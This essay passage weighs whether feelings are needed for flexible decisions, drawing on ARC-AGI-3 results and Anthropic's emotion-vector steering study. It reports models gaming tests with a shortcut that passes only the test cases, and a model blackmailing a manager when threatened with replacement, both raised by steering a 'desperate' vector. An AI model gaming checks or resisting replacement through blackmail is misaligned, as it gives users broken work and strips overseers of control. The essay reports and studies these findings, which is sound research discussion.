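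A weaker model can do something similar with help. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on a freely available language model. The system tests a guess about the rules with a few moves, then records in a file whether the guess was confirmed or ruled out. It scored 75.56 on a competition's public leaderboard without a separately learned strategy for exploring.

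Frieder designed this system for the competition, so some of the good judgement was Frieder's. The Foundation had seen how much a designer can contribute when a purpose-built setup raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game, though the same setup left it at 0 on another. The designer's contribution is less of a problem for GPT-6 Astra, since neither of ARC Prize's two setups tells the model how to play.

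Developers may also have trained their models on large numbers of imitation games. The Foundation believes that something like this happened, perhaps by accident, with its earlier puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' code for turning numbers into colours without being told it. Practice on imitations would make the private games more familiar than they look, and good play would then depend more on habit. But the private games were designed to differ from the published ones, and most of the human testers had presumably played video games before, too.

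### What the games leave out

Nothing in an ARC-AGI-3 game moves until the player acts. In contrast, Simon's flying stone would keep moving while a person was thinking, and the air in the room full of carbon dioxide would keep harming them.

The models are also expensive to run. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The human testers cost about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished, and ARC Prize estimates that the energy a brain uses on a game costs less than a tenth of a cent. Solms could therefore make a weaker claim, that feelings let an animal choose well quickly and using little energy. That may be true, but brains also use little energy on unconscious processes, so their efficiency could come from the way neurons work rather than from feelings.

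The games have fixed rules and a definite end, and ARC Prize accepts that they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model impressive but expects it to have many problems with open-ended tasks. In real life, someone visiting a bereaved friend may get no clear sign of whether the visit helped. So if these models feel nothing, their results refute the claim that feelings are necessary for solving unfamiliar problems whose rules a player can discover by trying things. The results are much weaker evidence about problems in which it is hard to tell what success would be.

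### Guessing and inventing

Current models still judge badly in some situations. For example, when they don't know the answer to a factual question, they sometimes guess instead of declining to answer.

A person asked for a date they barely remember may feel doubt and say they aren't sure. Perhaps language models guess in such cases because no feeling of doubt stops them.

Training offers a simpler explanation. Suppose a developer gives a model 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If the model has a 20 per cent chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and declining earns none, so it learns to guess. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, and the model learns to decline unless it is more than 50 per cent sure. Neither calculation involves feelings. If a lack of feeling impaired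 the models' decisions under uncertainty in general, it should also have impaired their play on ARC-AGI-3.

Invention is a harder case. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team thinks that leading models can now work through open problems once someone has stated them formally. One example the team gives is Levent Alpöge's proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The team's next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, will test whether models can produce new ideas instead of applying known ones.

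The missing-feelings explanation is more appealing here. Researchers can't try every idea, and excitement about an odd result may keep someone working on it for months when a less excited person would have moved on. This is close to de Sousa's view that emotion determines what is worth considering, and to Tuckett and Nikolic's view that conviction gets people to act. But Claude contributed to a proof of a famous conjecture, which also depended on picking promising ideas out of many. Alpöge may have supplied some of that judgement, so the example doesn't show whether a model could have managed alone.

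Training could also explain why models would be worse at inventing than at programming. A computer can check a program immediately, so developers can train a model on millions of checked attempts, whereas testing a research idea may take months. The Foundation's paper similarly notes that reasoning models do well on familiar subjects where their answers can be checked exactly. A lack of feeling can't explain the contrast by itself, because the models would lack feeling in both kinds of work. Better evidence for Solms's view would be a failure that persisted after plenty of training on the same kind of task and also appeared in people who had lost the relevant feeling.

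### Vectors for 171 emotions

Language models may contain something that serves some of the functions of feelings. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for it in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They first had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "desperate" and "brooding", with each story about a character feeling that emotion.

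A language model's artificial neurons produce a long list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) it reads. The researchers averaged these numbers over all the stories about one emotion, then subtracted the average over the stories about all the emotions to get a vector for that emotion. Suppose there were only two numbers. If stories about fear averaged (7, 3) and all the stories averaged (4, 4), the vector for "afraid" would be (3, −1). The researchers also removed patterns common in unemotional text. They could then measure how strongly a vector was present in new text, or add it to the model's activity, which they call steering.

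The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user mentioned taking Tylenol, and only the dose changed. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. The vectors differed most along a dimension corresponding to valence, which had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this relationship surprising, since much simpler programs might pick up the same pattern from the words alone.

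The researchers then tested whether the vectors affect what the model prefers. They had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, the kind of score that ranks chess players by their wins and losses. "Be trusted with something important to someone" was rated 2465, while helping someone cheat elderly people out of their savings was rated 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to have lower ones (−0.74).

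These correlations don't show that the vectors influence the choice. Anthropic trains its models to refuse fraud, and a description of fraud would activate "hostile" whether or not the vector affected the choice. So the researchers steered the model as it read half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, this means the model would pick an activity over a rival that was equally rated before steering about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile".

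This resembles Panksepp's experiments, in which a current in the brain changed what a rat sought or avoided, and it has a similar weakness. Adding "blissful" to the words for an activity may make the model treat the activity as more pleasant, as a glowing description would. That could change the choice without improving the model's own state. The model also only had to state a preference, not carry out the activity.

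### Desperation and cheating

A more revealing experiment used programming tasks that the model couldn't complete honestly. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), gives the example of a program that has to add up lists of numbers faster than is possible. The model's first attempt was correct but too slow. It then wrote a shortcut that relied on a mathematical property shared by the lists in the tests. The shortcut passed the tests but wouldn't work on other lists.

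The "desperate" vector started low, rose after each failure, jumped when the model considered cheating and fell once the tests passed. Adding the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more often, and adding the "calm" vector made it cheat less.

This closely resembles the error signal in Solms's theory, since it grew as things went worse, faded as they went better and pushed the model towards a different approach. But the new approach was bad for anybody who needed the program. A signal that an approach is failing can make an agent try another without helping it choose a better one.

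In another test, an early version of the model played an assistant at a fictional company that was about to replace it, and could use a secret to blackmail the manager responsible. It did so 22 per cent of the time. Strengthening the "desperate" vector increased blackmail, and strengthening the "calm" vector reduced it. Weakening the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, so something like nervousness had been restraining the model in this case. Moderately strengthening the "angry" vector increased blackmail too, but when it was strengthened a lot, the model told the whole company the secret and could no longer use it as a threat.

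Strengthening the model's representation of desperation sometimes led it to cheat while its written reasoning remained calm and methodical. Winkielman's thirsty students likewise drank more after being shown happy faces, without reporting a better mood. In both cases an emotional signal changed behaviour without appearing in the model's reasoning or the students' reports. The students may have felt something too slight to report, but it isn't clear that the model had anything to feel.

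Sofroniew and colleagues call these states functional emotions, and stress that they don't imply any experience. They also found no lasting emotional state in the model's neural activity. The vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current text. If Claude writes a story about a frightened sailor, the "afraid" vector represents the sailor's fear. The model may still respond consistently to a sad user without a lasting state, because it can use earlier parts of the conversation. Thirst, by contrast, belongs to the thirsty animal and normally lasts until it drinks.

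The study covers a single model, examined by its own developer. The researchers point out that their method would also find vectors for hunger or soreness, so finding one for an emotion isn't evidence that the model has the emotion. The steering results are better evidence, and they support a machine version of the signal claim. Repeating them with a model playing ARC-AGI-3 would be useful. If weakening every emotion vector left its play unchanged, flexible exploration wouldn't need even functional emotions. If the model kept repeating failed moves, the vectors would be serving some of the functions that Solms attributes to feelings, but we still wouldn't know whether the model felt anything.

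### Nothing at stake

Someone who thinks feelings are necessary for flexible decisions could argue that a language model has nothing to lose. It doesn't starve if it misreads a game, so it isn't making the kind of decisions animals make.

The models had nothing at stake, yet they matched or beat people at exploring unfamiliar games. This is harder to explain if feelings are necessary for flexible decisions. The human testers also had little at stake beyond $5 for each game they finished. Perhaps they still cared about winning because evolution has made people care about doing well, whereas the models needed an instruction to win. In that case, feelings explain why people explore without being told to, and an instruction can take the place of those feelings.

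The reply seems more promising for the factual questions, since the model loses nothing by answering wrongly. The prospect of embarrassment makes people careful about bluffing. But a penalty during training can also make a model careful, as the example with the points suggests. The penalty works by changing the strength of connections in the network, and the model need not dread it.

Sofroniew's group also saw the "desperate" representation become active during a long programming session, when Claude noticed that it was running through its token budget, the amount of text it could still process. This is a little like an animal running short of food, except that the model doesn't have to replenish its budget to go on existing. The model may have learned from human writing that people who are running out of something are often desperate.

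### Judgement borrowed from people who feel

The other reply is that language models learned from people who do have feelings. People have written billions of sentences about what frightened them, what they regretted and when they decided to give up. A model that predicts those sentences well can act sensibly without feeling anything, because its judgement comes from people whose feelings guided them.

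Anthropic's findings give this some support. Anthropic reports that the emotion vectors come mostly from the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Representing anger helps the model predict what an angry customer will write next. Later training adjusts how the vectors respond. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it strengthened the responses of the "gloomy" and "reflective" vectors and weakened those of the "enthusiastic" vector.

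A model's success could show that a decision-maker need not feel, while leaving open whether feelings were needed somewhere in the history of its skills. Similarly, a cook with no sense of taste can make a good soup from a recipe by someone who tasted it many times, but that doesn't show the recipe could have existed if nobody had ever tasted anything. The claim that feelings were needed somewhere in the history of a model's skills is much weaker than the one Solms's theory suggests. The person in the burning building is supposed to need the feeling of suffocation at that moment, and someone else having felt it before wouldn't help.

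How much of a model's performance borrowing explains depends on the task. A model that gives good advice about visiting a grieving friend was probably trained on thousands of accounts of such visits. ARC-AGI-3 leaves less to borrow because it excludes language and cultural knowledge. The models in spring 2026 still borrowed some ideas, such as that a game was really Tetris, but these often led to mistakes. The later models may still have borrowed a more general method, such as testing one guess at a time and writing down the result, but people also learn that method from teachers and books.

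A stronger test would use a system that had never learned from human writing. Faisal mentions a small step towards this, a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. In that earlier benchmark, a system sees a few examples of a pattern and has to produce the missing picture, so it doesn't need to explore. People also designed the model and its training. If a system like this learned to play ARC-AGI-3 as well as people do, borrowing from text couldn't explain its success. If the system were ruled out as evidence because it might have borrowed its judgement from its programmers, who have feelings, then no machine built by people could count against the necessity claim.
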